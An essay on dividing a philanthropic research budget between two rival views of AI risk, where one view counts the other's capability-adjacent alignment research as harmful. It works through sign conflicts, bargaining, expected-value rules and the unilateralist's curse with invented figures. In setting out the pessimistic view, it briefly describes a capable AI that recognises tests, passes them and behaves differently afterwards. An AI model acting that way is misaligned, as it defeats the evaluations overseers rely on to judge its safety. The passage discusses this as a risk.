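# Splitting a research budget between rival views of AI risk when one view's favoured work is harmful by the other's lights

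## Separate budgets for rival views of AI risk

Worldview diversification is a way for philanthropic donors to divide a budget when they find several broad outlooks on doing good plausible and cannot settle which is right. They give each outlook a substantial share of the budget and spend that share on the projects the outlook favours. The funder most closely associated with the method is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

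The method can also apply to disagreements within a single field. People in AI safety, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree sharply about where the danger lies and how to avert it. A funder unsure who is right can split its money between the rival views. This works well as long as neither side's projects are harmful by the other's standards. That may not hold in AI safety, because some researchers think that work their colleagues consider essential makes a catastrophe more likely.

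### How Open Philanthropy came to divide its money

Open Philanthropy published its reasons in December 2016 in *Worldview Diversification*, an essay by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky (2016) used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs mix factual claims, moral values and habits of reasoning, which are often impossible to separate cleanly.

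In one illustration, he compared a charity that hands out malaria nets with campaigns to get hens out of cages. By his figures, the nets saved a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns achieved the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. Someone who values the two kinds of year equally must conclude that the campaigns do roughly 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who thinks hens do not suffer in a way that matters must conclude that they do none.

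Karnofsky took seriously the option of choosing the worldview that seems like the best guess and spending the whole budget on it. This follows from maximising expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the others, even a 1% chance that it is right makes it the best bet. A foundation also lacks an investor's reason to hedge, because doing no good does not bankrupt it.

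His first reply was that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or risks from AI, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose a funder divides a budget into ten equal shares and chooses among ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as each of the others. If one share does X good under any of the other nine, giving each worldview one share does 14X in total (5X from the best and 9X from the rest), while giving all ten shares to the best does only 10X (twice 5X).

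Karnofsky then allowed for error by supposing that one of the ten, nobody knows which, has a true value of 1,000X and another has a true value of zero. Spreading the money yields at least 1,008X, because one share is certain to go to the one worth 1,000X, while concentrating it yields about 208X on average.

The calculation depends on the worldviews being roughly comparable. Karnofsky conceded that diminishing returns would not justify diversification if one worldview offered orders of magnitude more value than the others. He thought the plausible ones were "in the same ballpark" because ordinary betting odds did not fully capture his uncertainty, and with more careful thought any of them might turn out to be the best guide.

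Karnofsky had a separate argument for people who doubt that anyone can add up good across worldviews at all. Imagine people with irreconcilable values who must agree on a rule for spending before any of them knows who will end up rich (philosophers call this a veil of ignorance). They would plausibly agree that whoever gets the money should fund everybody's causes up to the point where returns fall off. Under the ten-to-two guess, the rich party loses about half of what it could have achieved for its own cause, and the others end up with far more than they would have had. He also pointed to option value, since a foundation with experienced staff in several fields can move quickly if it changes its mind about which matters most.

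He gave no rule for the size of the shares, and he did not recommend the practice to individuals giving $100,000 a year or less. In a January 2018 update, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own criteria for judging grants. It expected at least half of the money to go to buckets concerned with the long-term future and about a tenth to straightforward charity. It also expected to subdivide buckets where people inside them disagreed about other worldview questions.

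The organisation's current account, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, has four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing, which favours measurable improvements in people's lives, often the lives of the very poor.
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which is about preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's prospects.
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which favours discoveries whose benefits compound.
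- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern to animals.

Coefficient Giving has shifted its emphasis since 2016. It now rests its case chiefly on the moral-philosophical claim that these worldviews involve different units of good, with no neutral scale for comparing them. It allocates money roughly according to how credible it finds each worldview, and says it has no "precise formula" for the balance.

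### The same idea, one level down

Work on AI catastrophe falls inside one of the four, Global Catastrophic Risk. On its *Navigating Transformative AI* page, Coefficient Giving counts more than 570 AI grants and lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the dangers. The four-way division does not show how to divide money among people who agree that AI could be catastrophic but disagree about nearly everything that follows from that. A funder who gives each of those camps its own budget is applying worldview diversification at a finer level. In its statement on worldviews, Coefficient Giving does not claim to divide its AI money this way.

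The simplest rule is a proportional split, in which each view's share of the budget equals the funder's credence in that view. Credence here means the probability the funder gives to the view being right.

Not all of the original arguments for separate budgets apply to AI risk. The moral argument mostly doesn't, since people who disagree about AI risk usually agree in wanting to avoid catastrophe and disagree about what will happen and how to reason about it. Open Philanthropy recognised in 2018 that it could treat worldviews either as agents with different goals, who might make deals with one another, or as rival beliefs about facts, to which a funder assigns probabilities. Disagreements about AI look much more like rival beliefs. The arguments from diminishing returns and option value still apply well enough. So does the argument from deep uncertainty, because the evidence that would settle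 the disagreement has to come from systems far more capable than any that now exist.

### Two views of AI risk

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. A system's capabilities are what it can do. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defines capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable models.

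Safety research and capabilities research overlap. Anthropic observed that new methods for training models to be helpful and honest are often commercially valuable as well. It also mentioned a continuing debate over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was safety research. Anthropic thought it was. Capability spillover is the degree to which safety work also makes AI systems more powerful, more useful or quicker to arrive. Alignment research with a lot of spillover is called capability-adjacent.

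Opinions about AI risk vary in many ways at once. Two stylised views capture the disagreement that matters most for a divided budget.

A holder of View A would say, roughly, that the ways powerful AI could go wrong are already showing up in weaker form, in models that flatter or mislead their users. On this view, people will learn to correct these faults as engineers correct any others, by trying remedies on the real system and observing the results. Nobody can work out by reasoning alone which problems will matter, so the most informative research uses the most capable models. Safety researchers therefore have to work with the frontier labs, which own those models, decide how to train them, and must adopt a remedy for it to protect anyone.

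Anthropic made most of this argument in its 2023 statement. It added that some safety methods work only on large models, including debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question, and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers against a list of written principles. But Anthropic did not fully accept View A. It warned that fixes for current problems might not work on later ones, since some problems might appear only once systems can deceive people.

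That warning is central to View B. Its holders think the faults of present models are the easy ones, and that fixing them reveals little about the faults that would be fatal. A system much more capable than its overseers could recognise a test, pass it, and behave differently afterwards, so a safe system and a dangerous one would look the same under test. Methods developed on weaker systems would then get their first real trial on a system whose failure nobody could reverse. On this view, people need more time to develop a theory of how such systems behave or to build institutions able to stop a dangerous project, and anything that brings powerful systems closer reduces that time.

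Anthropic described a similar "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right course would be to put collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. It also noted that the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The choice between the views is therefore hard to settle by waiting for data, since people on both sides expect the coming years to look fairly encouraging.

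If each camp had its own budget, holders of View A would fund experiments on frontier models and joint projects with the labs. Holders of View B would fund theoretical work that needs no frontier model, along with legal and diplomatic work that might slow AI development.

### What a mistaken bet costs

The arguments for dividing the money assume that a share given to a mistaken view is at worst wasted. Karnofsky described the worst case as "failing to do any good". In his example with errors, the lowest value among the ten worldviews is zero. Coefficient Giving likewise observes that work against factory farming looks "worthless" to someone who gives animals no moral weight.

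The agreement behind the veil of ignorance is attractive because each party gives up only some money. A party has much less reason to sign if it expects the others to spend that money undoing its work. Option value also seems a weaker reason for a funder to keep staff and expertise in reserve if their field may be doing damage.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend proportional splitting in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They imagine a donor, Jane, who is torn between two moral theories. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and the other that she should support soup kitchens near home. They think she should divide her fortune in proportion to her credence in each theory, and they say that large donors, including Moskovitz and Tuna, apparently follow the same principle.

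They then list what makes this answer appealing in Jane's case. The first item is that the two projects are independent, since soup kitchens "neither thwart nor promote" deworming. They say things are different when the projects aren't independent. In another of their cases, Jane is torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong, so she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme. The two halves cancel out, and by the standards of both theories she might as well have done nothing. Kaczmarek and his co-authors treat this as a serious defect in literal proportional splitting and build a theory of bargaining to repair it.

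Independence also fails for the two causes in Karnofsky's illustration. A child who survives malaria may grow up to eat meat from factory farms, which people who give weight to animals count as a harm. The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, traces the first explicit description of this worry to a 2009 post. In *The Meat Eater Problem*, Plant (2022) estimates that Americans consume about five years of chicken life for every year they live. If a farmed chicken's life is nearly as bad as a human life is good, saving the average meat eater does more harm than good. Plant claims only that reasonable people could accept this, and the families who receive malaria nets probably eat far less chicken than Americans do. Still, Karnofsky's comparison gave the nets a positive value even for someone who counts a hen's year as equal to a person's, and that person has the most reason to doubt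 that the nets do good overall.

A project is in sign conflict when holders of one view think it is beneficial and holders of another think it is harmful, not merely useless. The term describes what people believe, not whether the project actually does harm. Most disagreements between funders involve no sign conflict. If a holder of View B thinks research on chatbot flattery is pointless, the complaint is about waste, and a proportional split deals with that tolerably well.

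The conflict is one-sided when only one view's favoured work is harmful by the other's standards. For example, malaria nets may do harm by the standards of someone who gives weight to animals, while someone who gives animals no weight sees hen campaigns only as a waste of money. The conflict is two-sided when each view's favoured work is harmful by the other's standards, as with fertility and contraception.

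The objections between Views A and B could run one way or both ways. Holders of View B may object to alignment research on frontier models, and to partnerships with the labs, because they think these hasten the arrival of powerful systems. Whether holders of View A object in return depends on how the other camp spends its share. Theoretical work would take only money they could have spent, but a successful campaign to slow the labs would also take away the models they want to study. Anthropic warned in 2023 that too much caution could leave safety researchers working far behind the frontier, "dramatically slowing down what we see as vital research".

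## How harm between budgets changes the arithmetic

In Kaczmarek and colleagues' example, Jane's self-cancelling donations stem from two theories she finds equally plausible, total utilitarianism, which favours the fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which favours contraception. Jane could also give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets to children. The nets have some value under both theories, though much less than each theory's first choice.

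In the paper's rough numbers, Jane's whole fortune is worth +10 to a total utilitarian and −10 to an anti-natalist if she spends it on fertility, and the reverse if she spends it on contraception. Spending it on nets is worth +3 to both. Her fortune is tiny compared with what the world already spends on these causes, so Kaczmarek and his co-authors assume that half the money does half as much. An even split between fertility and contraception then scores 5 − 5 = 0 on both theories, while nets score 3.

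They imagine that each theory has a representative who controls half of the money. From the utilitarian representative's standpoint, her half adds 5 if it goes to fertility and 1.5 if it goes to nets, whatever the other representative does. The anti-natalist is in the same position. The four possible combinations come out as follows, with the utilitarian's score first:

| | Anti-natalist funds contraception | Anti-natalist funds nets |
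|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian funds fertility** | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| **Utilitarian funds nets** | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

Each representative does better by funding her own cause, and together they end up with nothing.

### The Each-We Dilemma

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) called this structure an Each-We Dilemma, a case in which, if each person does better by the standards of some theory, the group does worse by those same standards. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each look after themselves are both worse off than if neither had. Parfit showed that the same thing can happen to unselfish people. Two parents who cannot communicate might each be able to save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If both save their own child, both children suffer the greater harm.

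Parfit said such cases may occur when a theory gives different people different aims, each person's success depends partly on what the others do, and nobody's choice influences anybody else's. He added that consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes, cannot produce these dilemmas, because they give everyone the same aims.

Holders of View A and View B both want to prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree about what would prevent one. A holder of View B may therefore conclude that View A's budget is moving them further from their common goal. In this dilemma, different beliefs have the same effect as different aims. The funder creates the problem by appointing two agents and telling each to act on one set of beliefs. It can also remove Parfit's third condition by letting the two agents talk to each other and holding them to whatever they agree.

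Talking may not be enough if the parties can't be held to what they agree. Clark and Pummer's *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* (2019) gives an easier example, in which two people produce an outcome worth 10 if both act, −10 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Neither wants to go first, but once each is sure the other will act, both will, and neither has a reason to back out. Jane's representatives do have a reason, because if they agree on nets, either of them can move from 3 to 6.5 by quietly going back to her own cause. Kaczmarek and his co-authors resolve Jane's case with a contract that commits both halves to the nets, which is easy to enforce when a single donor makes all the payments.

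### When splitting is the worst option

A split can also be worse than doing nothing. In Mining Safari, a second case from the same paper, a flood threatens a quarry with 10 giraffes in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B. A rescuer can block one shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns those in the other. If the rescuer does nothing, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If the rescuer half-blocks both shafts, the water washes bricks and debris into them and all the animals die.

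The rescuer is equally torn between two theories of moral status. On Peter Singer's utilitarianism a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and on Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view it counts a quarter as much. If saving a giraffe is worth 1, the options score:

| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Half-block both | 0 | 0 |

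(The paper gives 16 and 8 for blocking neither, which does not match its own count of surviving animals. The ranking is the same either way.)

A literal proportional split gives each theory half the bricks, which results in the bottom row, the worst outcome on both views. The two theories disagree about every other comparison in the table.

Compared with doing nothing, blocking Shaft B gains 2 on Singer's view and loses 4 on Kagan's, while blocking Shaft A gains 1 on Kagan's view and loses 8 on Singer's. Splitting the bricks evenly loses 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's. If half the bricks had half of each effect, it would lose only 3 and 1.5. Most of the damage comes from combining the two projects, and a funder who assessed each one separately would miss it.

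Something similar could happen in AI safety, though this is a guess. If a funder pays one team to work inside a frontier lab and another to campaign for the lab's closure, the lab might withdraw the first team's access because of the campaign, and the campaign's allies might distrust the campaign because of the team inside the lab. Neither loss would occur if the funder backed only one of the projects.

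The problem in Mining Safari is easier to avoid than the one in Jane's case. Kaczmarek and his co-authors point out that the real Singer and Kagan would never both insist on their own shaft, because each would drop his plan on learning the other's. Jane's representatives already know each other's plans, but this doesn't help them.

### How good a shared project has to be

A simple calculation shows when two views would do better to pool their money. Suppose each controls a budget of one unit. Each view's favoured project is worth *a* per unit by that view's standards and does *h* of harm per unit by the other's. A shared project is worth *c* per unit to both.

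If each view funds its own project, each gains *a* from its own spending and loses *h* from the other's, for a total of *a* − *h*. If both put their money into the shared project, two units go into it and each view gets 2*c*. Both views therefore prefer the shared project when 2*c* is greater than *a* − *h*, or

*c* > (*a* − *h*) / 2.

When there is no harm, *h* is zero and the shared project has to be more than half as good as each view's favourite. Projects that people with very different beliefs both rate that highly are probably rare.

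Harm quickly lowers the bar for a joint project. If *a* is 10 and neither side's project does harm, the bar is 5. If *h* is 8, the bar falls to 1, so supporters of both views should be willing to give up a project worth 10 for one worth 2, provided the other side does the same. If *h* is 10, the bar is zero, and if *h* is higher still, both sides would accept a joint project that did slight harm.

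Jane's nets are worth 3, which is above her bar of zero because *a* and *h* are both 10. If fertility and contraception had been useless to each other's supporters rather than harmful, the bar would have been 5, and she would have done better to split her money between them than to buy nets.

A budget-holder who takes the other's spending as fixed does better by funding their own view's project whenever *a* is greater than *c*, however large *h* is. An Each-We Dilemma therefore arises whenever *c* lies between (*a* − *h*)/2 and *a*. With *a* at 10, that range runs from 5 to 10 when there is no harm and from 1 to 10 when *h* is 8. As the harm grows, there are more cases in which two sensible budget-holders will each turn down an arrangement that both would prefer.

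Two of the assumptions matter a good deal, and the first is equal budgets. If one view's supporters control a share *s* of the money, they prefer the shared project only when *c* is greater than *sa* − (1 − *s*)*h*. With *a* at 10 and *h* at 8, supporters with 70% of the budget need a shared project worth more than 4.6 per unit, while those with 30% would accept anything above −2.6. The side with more money has much less to gain from a deal because it causes more harm than it suffers.

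The second assumption is constant returns, meaning that the hundredth unit does as much good as the first. Karnofsky's case for diversifying depended on diminishing returns. If a shared project soon runs out of good uses for money, doubling its budget will less than double its value, so the project needs a higher starting value to justify pooling.

### The worked budget

The same arithmetic applies to Views A and B. Consider a funder with 100 units of money, a credence of 50% in each view, and constant returns on every project. The funder can support capability-adjacent research, theoretical research, or a shared project that both camps think useful (perhaps work to stop thieves from stealing powerful models). The value of one unit is:

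| | By View A's standards | By View B's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-adjacent research | +10 | −8 |
| Theoretical research | 0 | +10 |
| Shared project | +4 | +4 |

These numbers are invented to show how different rules behave, and nobody has measured anything like them. Both columns use the same scale, which is easier to justify here than in Jane's case because both views are about the chance of a catastrophe.

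The −8 is a net figure. It already accounts for any good that holders of View B think the alignment research does, the harm they think it does by hastening the arrival of dangerous systems, and the chance that a lab would have done it anyway. Someone who holds View B but thinks the labs would have done nearly all of this research regardless should use a number much closer to zero.

Under a proportional split, each view gets 50 units. View A's holders spend theirs on capability-adjacent research, which is worth 50 × 10 = 500 by their standards. Theoretical research has no value or harm by those standards, so they value the whole programme at 500. View B's holders spend theirs on theoretical research, which is also worth 500 by their standards, but they count the capability-adjacent research as 50 × 8 = 400 of harm, so they value the whole programme at only 100.

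If B's holders had thought capability-adjacent research useless rather than harmful, the programme would have been worth 500 to them. They control the same money in both cases, so a funder who looked only at the budget shares would see no difference.

The result gets worse for B as the funder's credence in A rises. If that credence is *p*, B's holders control 100(1 − *p*) units and A's holders control 100*p*. The total by B's standards is 1,000(1 − *p*) − 800*p*, or 1,000 − 1,800*p*.

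| Credence in View A | Total by A's standards | Total by B's standards | B's total if A's research were merely useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 550 | 750 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| 60% | 600 | −80 | 400 |
| 75% | 750 | −350 | 250 |

The total by View B's standards reaches zero when *p* is 5/9, or about 56%. Above that, someone who holds View B would rather the funder spent nothing, even though up to 44% of the budget still goes to the work they think most important.

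The threshold is 10/(10 + *h*), where 10 is the value of the project B's holders favour and *h* is the harm per unit they think the research does. If they put the harm at 2, they would want the funder to keep spending until its credence in A passed 83%. If they put it at 20, they would want it to stop at 33%.

This quantifies how much Karnofsky's agreement behind the veil of ignorance is weakened. A holder of View B who expected a 40% share would reject the agreement, because the other 60% would do more harm than that share could undo.

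A funder with 60% credence in View A could reasonably reply that B is probably wrong, so the harm is probably imaginary. But giving that reply means weighing the gains by A's standards against the losses by B's standards, according to how likely each view is to be right. A funder willing to do that has begun a single expected-value calculation across both views and may no longer need separate budgets.

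The shared project doesn't easily resolve the conflict in the worked budget. Spending all 100 units on it would give each view 400. B's holders would gladly accept that, since the split gives them only 100, but A's holders would get less than the 500 they get from the split. Because the conflict is one-sided, A's bar stays at 5 while B's falls to 1, so a project worth 4 clears only B's.

Now suppose B's holders spent their half on a campaign to slow the labs, worth +10 per unit by their own standards and −8 by A's. The split would then be worth 100 by either view's standards, and both sides would prefer the shared project. Agreement is easier when each side's work harms the other than when only one side's does, because both sides then have harm to avoid.

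### Harm that does not shrink with the budget

So far the harm has been proportional to the money, so halving View A's budget halves the harm by B's standards. This makes a proportional split look like insurance for a funder with only a small credence in A, since a small share can do only a little harm.

Research does not always work like that. A published method is available to everyone, and a lab can copy it without knowing how much it cost to discover. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others.

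*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb became public. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Each government's nuclear weapons budget was far larger than the magazine's budget, but that money could not keep the secret once one publisher had decided to print it.

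The worked budget changes if the harm comes all at once. Suppose B's holders lose 400 as soon as any capability-adjacent method is published, however much the funder spent on finding it. At 50% credence in View A, the total by B's standards is still 100. At 10%, it falls from 820 to 500. At 1%, View A controls one unit of money, which produces a gain of 10 by A's standards and a loss of 400 by B's. But a bigger budget for View A now does no extra harm, so at 90% the total by B's standards rises from −620 to −300.

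This is an extreme assumption, because a small budget is less likely to find anything worth copying. A middle case is probably more realistic. Suppose every 10 units spent on capability-adjacent research have a one-in-five chance of producing the method, and further copies of it add no harm. Ten units then do an expected harm of 80, as in the original table, but fifty units do about 270 instead of 400. Cutting a small budget still reduces the expected harm, but it doesn't reduce the size of the loss if the method is found.

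Nonrivalry applies to benefits too. If one published method makes every lab's models safer, a funder who halves A's share may lose either all of the benefit, by A's standards, or none of it.

Bostrom and his co-authors mainly studied what happens when many people can take the same irreversible step. In their model, several well-meaning agents estimate the value of an action, with random errors, and each goes ahead if their estimate is positive. If *q* is the chance that one agent correctly holds back from a harmful action, the chance that at least one of *N* agents goes ahead is 1 − *q*^*N*. The formula does not include the size of any agent's budget. For an action whose true value is −1, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about even with four agents and above 80% with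 ten. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

The model has two opposing implications for a divided budget. The funder has a bigger problem than random error, because it has deliberately given money to people because they believe in the disputed work, so one budget-holder is almost certain to go ahead. But by the same logic, if a dozen other funders and labs can do the research, one of them probably will, and a funder that refuses to pay for it prevents very little of the harm. A holder of View B should then think that the world is in more danger but that this funder's grants matter less.

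Bostrom and his co-authors observe that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one party can block something that needs everybody's cooperation, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. View B's holders might be able to block View A's work in this way. A small grant that led to one successful lawsuit or one new law could close off research that A's holders had funded with a much larger share of the budget.

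## One expected-value calculation for all views

A funder can also make one calculation for its whole budget. For each project, it estimates the value if View A is right and the value if View B is right, multiplies each figure by its credence in that view, and adds the two. It then gives all its money to the project with the highest total. Philosophers who apply this rule to rival moral theories call it maximising expected choice-worthiness, where an act's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for doing it according to a theory.

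In the worked budget, a unit of capability-adjacent research is worth +10 by View A's standards and −8 by View B's. If the funder's credence in A is *p*, the expected value is 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 18*p* − 8. Theoretical research is worth 0 by A's standards and +10 by B's, so its expected value is 10(1 − *p*). The shared project is worth 4 whichever view is right.

| Credence in View A | Capability-adjacent research | Theoretical research | Shared project |
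|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −3.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 65% | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

With 50% credence in each view, the funder spends all 100 units on theoretical research. That is worth 0 by View A's standards and 1,000 by View B's, while the proportional split is worth 500 by View A's and 100 by View B's. Weighted by the funder's credences, spending everything on theoretical research is worth 500 and the split is worth 300.

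Capability-adjacent research has a negative expected value when the credence in A is below 44%. Theoretical research is the best choice below 60%, the shared project between 60% and 67%, and capability-adjacent research above 67%.

The harm makes that last threshold so high. If B's holders thought capability-adjacent research useless rather than harmful, it would be the best choice at any credence in A above 50%, and the shared project would never be best. With a harm of 8, a funder who thinks A nearly twice as likely as B (65% to 35%) still spends nothing on the research that A's holders recommend.

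The rule also moves money abruptly. A funder whose credence in A rises from 59% to 61% moves its whole budget from theoretical research to the shared project. The change hardly matters by the funder's own reckoning, since the two projects are worth almost the same at 60%, but the programme's value by B's standards falls from 1,000 to 400.

### Whether the two views share a scale

The calculation adds figures from different views, so they must be in the same unit. Kaczmarek and colleagues think this requirement is the main weakness of the rule when the views are moral theories. A gambler can compare outcomes in dollars. But on an absolutist theory of duty every act is either permitted or forbidden, while on some forms of utilitarianism outcomes are only better or worse than one another. It is hard to see how many units of "better" equal one unit of "forbidden". Defenders of the rule, including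 MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord in their 2020 book on moral uncertainty, reply that a universal scale may exist, and the question remains controversial.

Views A and B look much more like the casino, because they disagree mainly about facts. Holders of both views could measure a project's value by how many percentage points it takes off the chance of catastrophe, and a funder could then weight the two estimates as it would two weather forecasts. The critics themselves say that expected value works best when the uncertainty is about facts.

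The objection still has some force, because views of AI risk also depend on values. Some people who oppose slowing AI down may count the diseases it could have helped to cure in the meantime, while others may give that very little weight compared with the risk of extinction. A funder can deal with this by using its own values and taking only predictions from each camp. For example, it would ask people who hold view B how much sooner a piece of research would bring dangerous systems, and decide for itself how bad that is.

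A harder problem is that the people who fill in the two columns may be used to numbers of different sizes, even if they use the same unit. Suppose B's holders tend to give figures twice as large as A's holders would give for the same effect. Without a correction, B's entries in the worked budget read −16, +20 and +8, and A's stay the same. Theoretical research then appears best up to a credence in A of 75%, and capability-adjacent research only above 80%, when the correct thresholds are 60% and 67%.

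The rule also gives more influence to whichever view has more at stake. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a donor who can save a child's life through malaria nets or give to a group that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. The donor thinks the religion is almost certainly false, but a saved soul is worth so much more by its standards that even a tiny credence could decide the choice. A milder version can happen with AI. If B's holders saw a much greater danger to reduce, making every figure in B's column 30 times as large, a 5% credence in B would be enough to send the whole budget to theoretical research. The stakes are at least limited here, since no project can reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 100 percentage points.

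Kaczmarek and colleagues have two other complaints about the rule. They find a good compromise between moral theories more attractive than a good gamble, and they object that the rule hardly ever recommends a proportional split. If Jane had 60% credence in a theory on which deworming is five times as good as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true, following the rule would mean giving everything to deworming.

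Neither complaint seems very strong when the uncertainty is about facts. A doctor who is 60% sure a patient has one disease and 40% sure it is another doesn't split the dose between two drugs just because both diagnoses are possible, especially if one drug is poisonous to people with the other disease.

### Inconsistent exchange rates

Sempere argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a funder with fixed budgets already compares views, and does so inconsistently. He imagines one budget for a "green" cause and another for a "red" one. If the last green grant produces 10 units of green good and the same money would have produced 2 units of red, the funder is acting as if 10 greens were worth more than 2 reds. If the last red grant produces 3 reds and the same money would have produced 5 greens, the funder is acting as if 3 reds were worth more than 5 greens. Together,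 the two choices imply that one green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

The next year's grants are different but the budgets are the same, so the funder's choices may imply a range that doesn't overlap with the first. If so, the funder has missed a Pareto improvement, a change that at least one party prefers and none rejects. It could have had more of both by moving money from red to green in one year and from green to red in the other.

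The worked budget has this problem within a single year. An even split funds capability-adjacent research and theoretical research but not the shared project. Moving one unit from capability-adjacent research to the shared project would lose 6 points by A's standards and gain 12 by B's, so refusing the move makes sense only if one of A's points counts for at least twice as much as one of B's. Moving one unit from theoretical research to the shared project would gain 4 points by A's standards and lose 6 by B's, so refusing that move makes sense only if one of A's points counts for at most one and a half times as much as one of B's. No exchange rate between A's points and B's satisfies both conditions.

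The split is worth 500 by A's standards and 100 by B's. Both camps would do better if the funder spent 30 units on capability-adjacent research, 15 on theoretical research and 55 on the shared project, which would make the programme worth 520 by A's standards and 130 by B's.

Sempere considers allowing trades between the budgets, but dislikes the idea because the exchange rate would depend on how well each side negotiates. He would prefer the funder to estimate how much it values progress in each area, then divide the money so that the last dollar spent in each is worth the same. Open Philanthropy had moved partway towards this with a principle of accepting a modest loss by one worldview's standards when there is an opportunity to do an unusually large amount of good by another's. Sempere thinks explicit relative values would handle such cases better.

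He conceded that nobody can yet make the estimates his solution needs, and that those for speculative work on the long-term future are "very rudimentary". He guessed that a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could get better ones for less than $10 million. That seems worth the money for a funder choosing between A and B, although the funder can't learn how a system more capable than any yet built will behave just by spending money.

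### What reason remains to split

Diminishing returns are still a good reason to spread money, and the expected-value rule accounts for them. Suppose all three projects follow Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does about twice the good, and that the harm from capability-adjacent research grows at the same rate. At 50% credence, the funder should keep moving money between projects until the last unit spent on each does the same expected good. That gives about 55 units to theoretical research, 40 to the shared project and 5 to capability-adjacent research. If capability-adjacent research did no harm by B's standards, it and theoretical research would each get about 37 units.

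The result is a mixed portfolio, but its shares depend on the projects' expected values and not directly on the credences, so it matches a proportional split only by coincidence. If the credence in A is below 44%, diminishing returns are no reason to fund capability-adjacent research, because even the first unit is expected to do harm. At a credence of 40%, a proportional split would still give it 40 units.

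A funder's distrust of its own credences is a weaker reason to split the budget than it sounds. With constant returns, being unsure about a probability has the same effect as holding the average probability. Suppose the funder thinks 30% and 70% are equally reasonable credences in View A. Capability-adjacent research is worth −2.6 at 30% and 4.6 at 70%, for an average of 1, which is also its value at 50%.

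Distrust of the estimates themselves matters more. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), written by a former lead on cost-effectiveness analysis at the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains that when estimates are uncertain, the option that looks best will probably turn out less good than expected, because errors in its favour helped put it at the top. A reader's comment on it cited a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on how this can make people predictably choose the wrong option when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The commenter worried that AI safety was such a case, since its value is far less certain than the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people.

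This could change the choice in the worked budget. Suppose a typical project is worth 2 per unit, and the funder has only enough evidence about theoretical research to trust half of its apparent advantage over a typical project. Its estimate then falls from 5 to 3.5. If the funder has good evidence about the shared project and leaves its estimate at 4, the shared project becomes the better choice. But the remedy is to correct the estimates before choosing the best project, because giving A's holders half the money would not correct them.

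Some of the doubt is about the expected-value rule itself. In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, Davis (2025), who runs the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that the evidence for any particular way of handling uncertainty about values is weak. He thinks that confident claims about which causes are best often depend on the choice of method. A funder could divide its money between methods, but it would then need a method for dividing it. The EA Forum's *Moral uncertainty* page describes this as a regress problem, because a person can be unsure which approach to uncertainty is right, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. The doubt about method is smaller in the A and B case, because the expected-value rule is least controversial for factual questions.

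Fairness is a reason to split when the views belong to people with a claim on the money. If a hundred donors pool their savings and half of them hold View A, a manager who spends nothing on the work that half favours has arguably wronged them, even if the manager's calculation is sound. A single donor torn between two views has no such reason to split. Most foundations are closer to the single donor, although they may want to keep good relations with researchers in both camps because they will need their advice later.

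### When the sign itself is unclear

All of these calculations assume that the funder can settle on a single credence, or at least on an average. Some philosophers think this is often unreasonable. They say that when the evidence is thin and points both ways, a person should have a range of credences, or more exactly a set of probability functions, none of which the evidence rules out. If a funder's credence in View A ranges from 30% to 70%, for example, the expected value of capability-adjacent research ranges from −2.6 to +4.6, and the funder can't say whether the research does good or harm.

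A range also leaves the proportional split undefined, since A's holders could get anywhere from 30 to 70 units. The funder needs a different rule, such as maximality, which rules out an option only if another has a higher expected value on every credence in the range. With a range of 30% to 70%, this permits spending everything on any of the three projects, because each is better than the others somewhere in the range. It rules out doing nothing, since the shared project is always worth 4.

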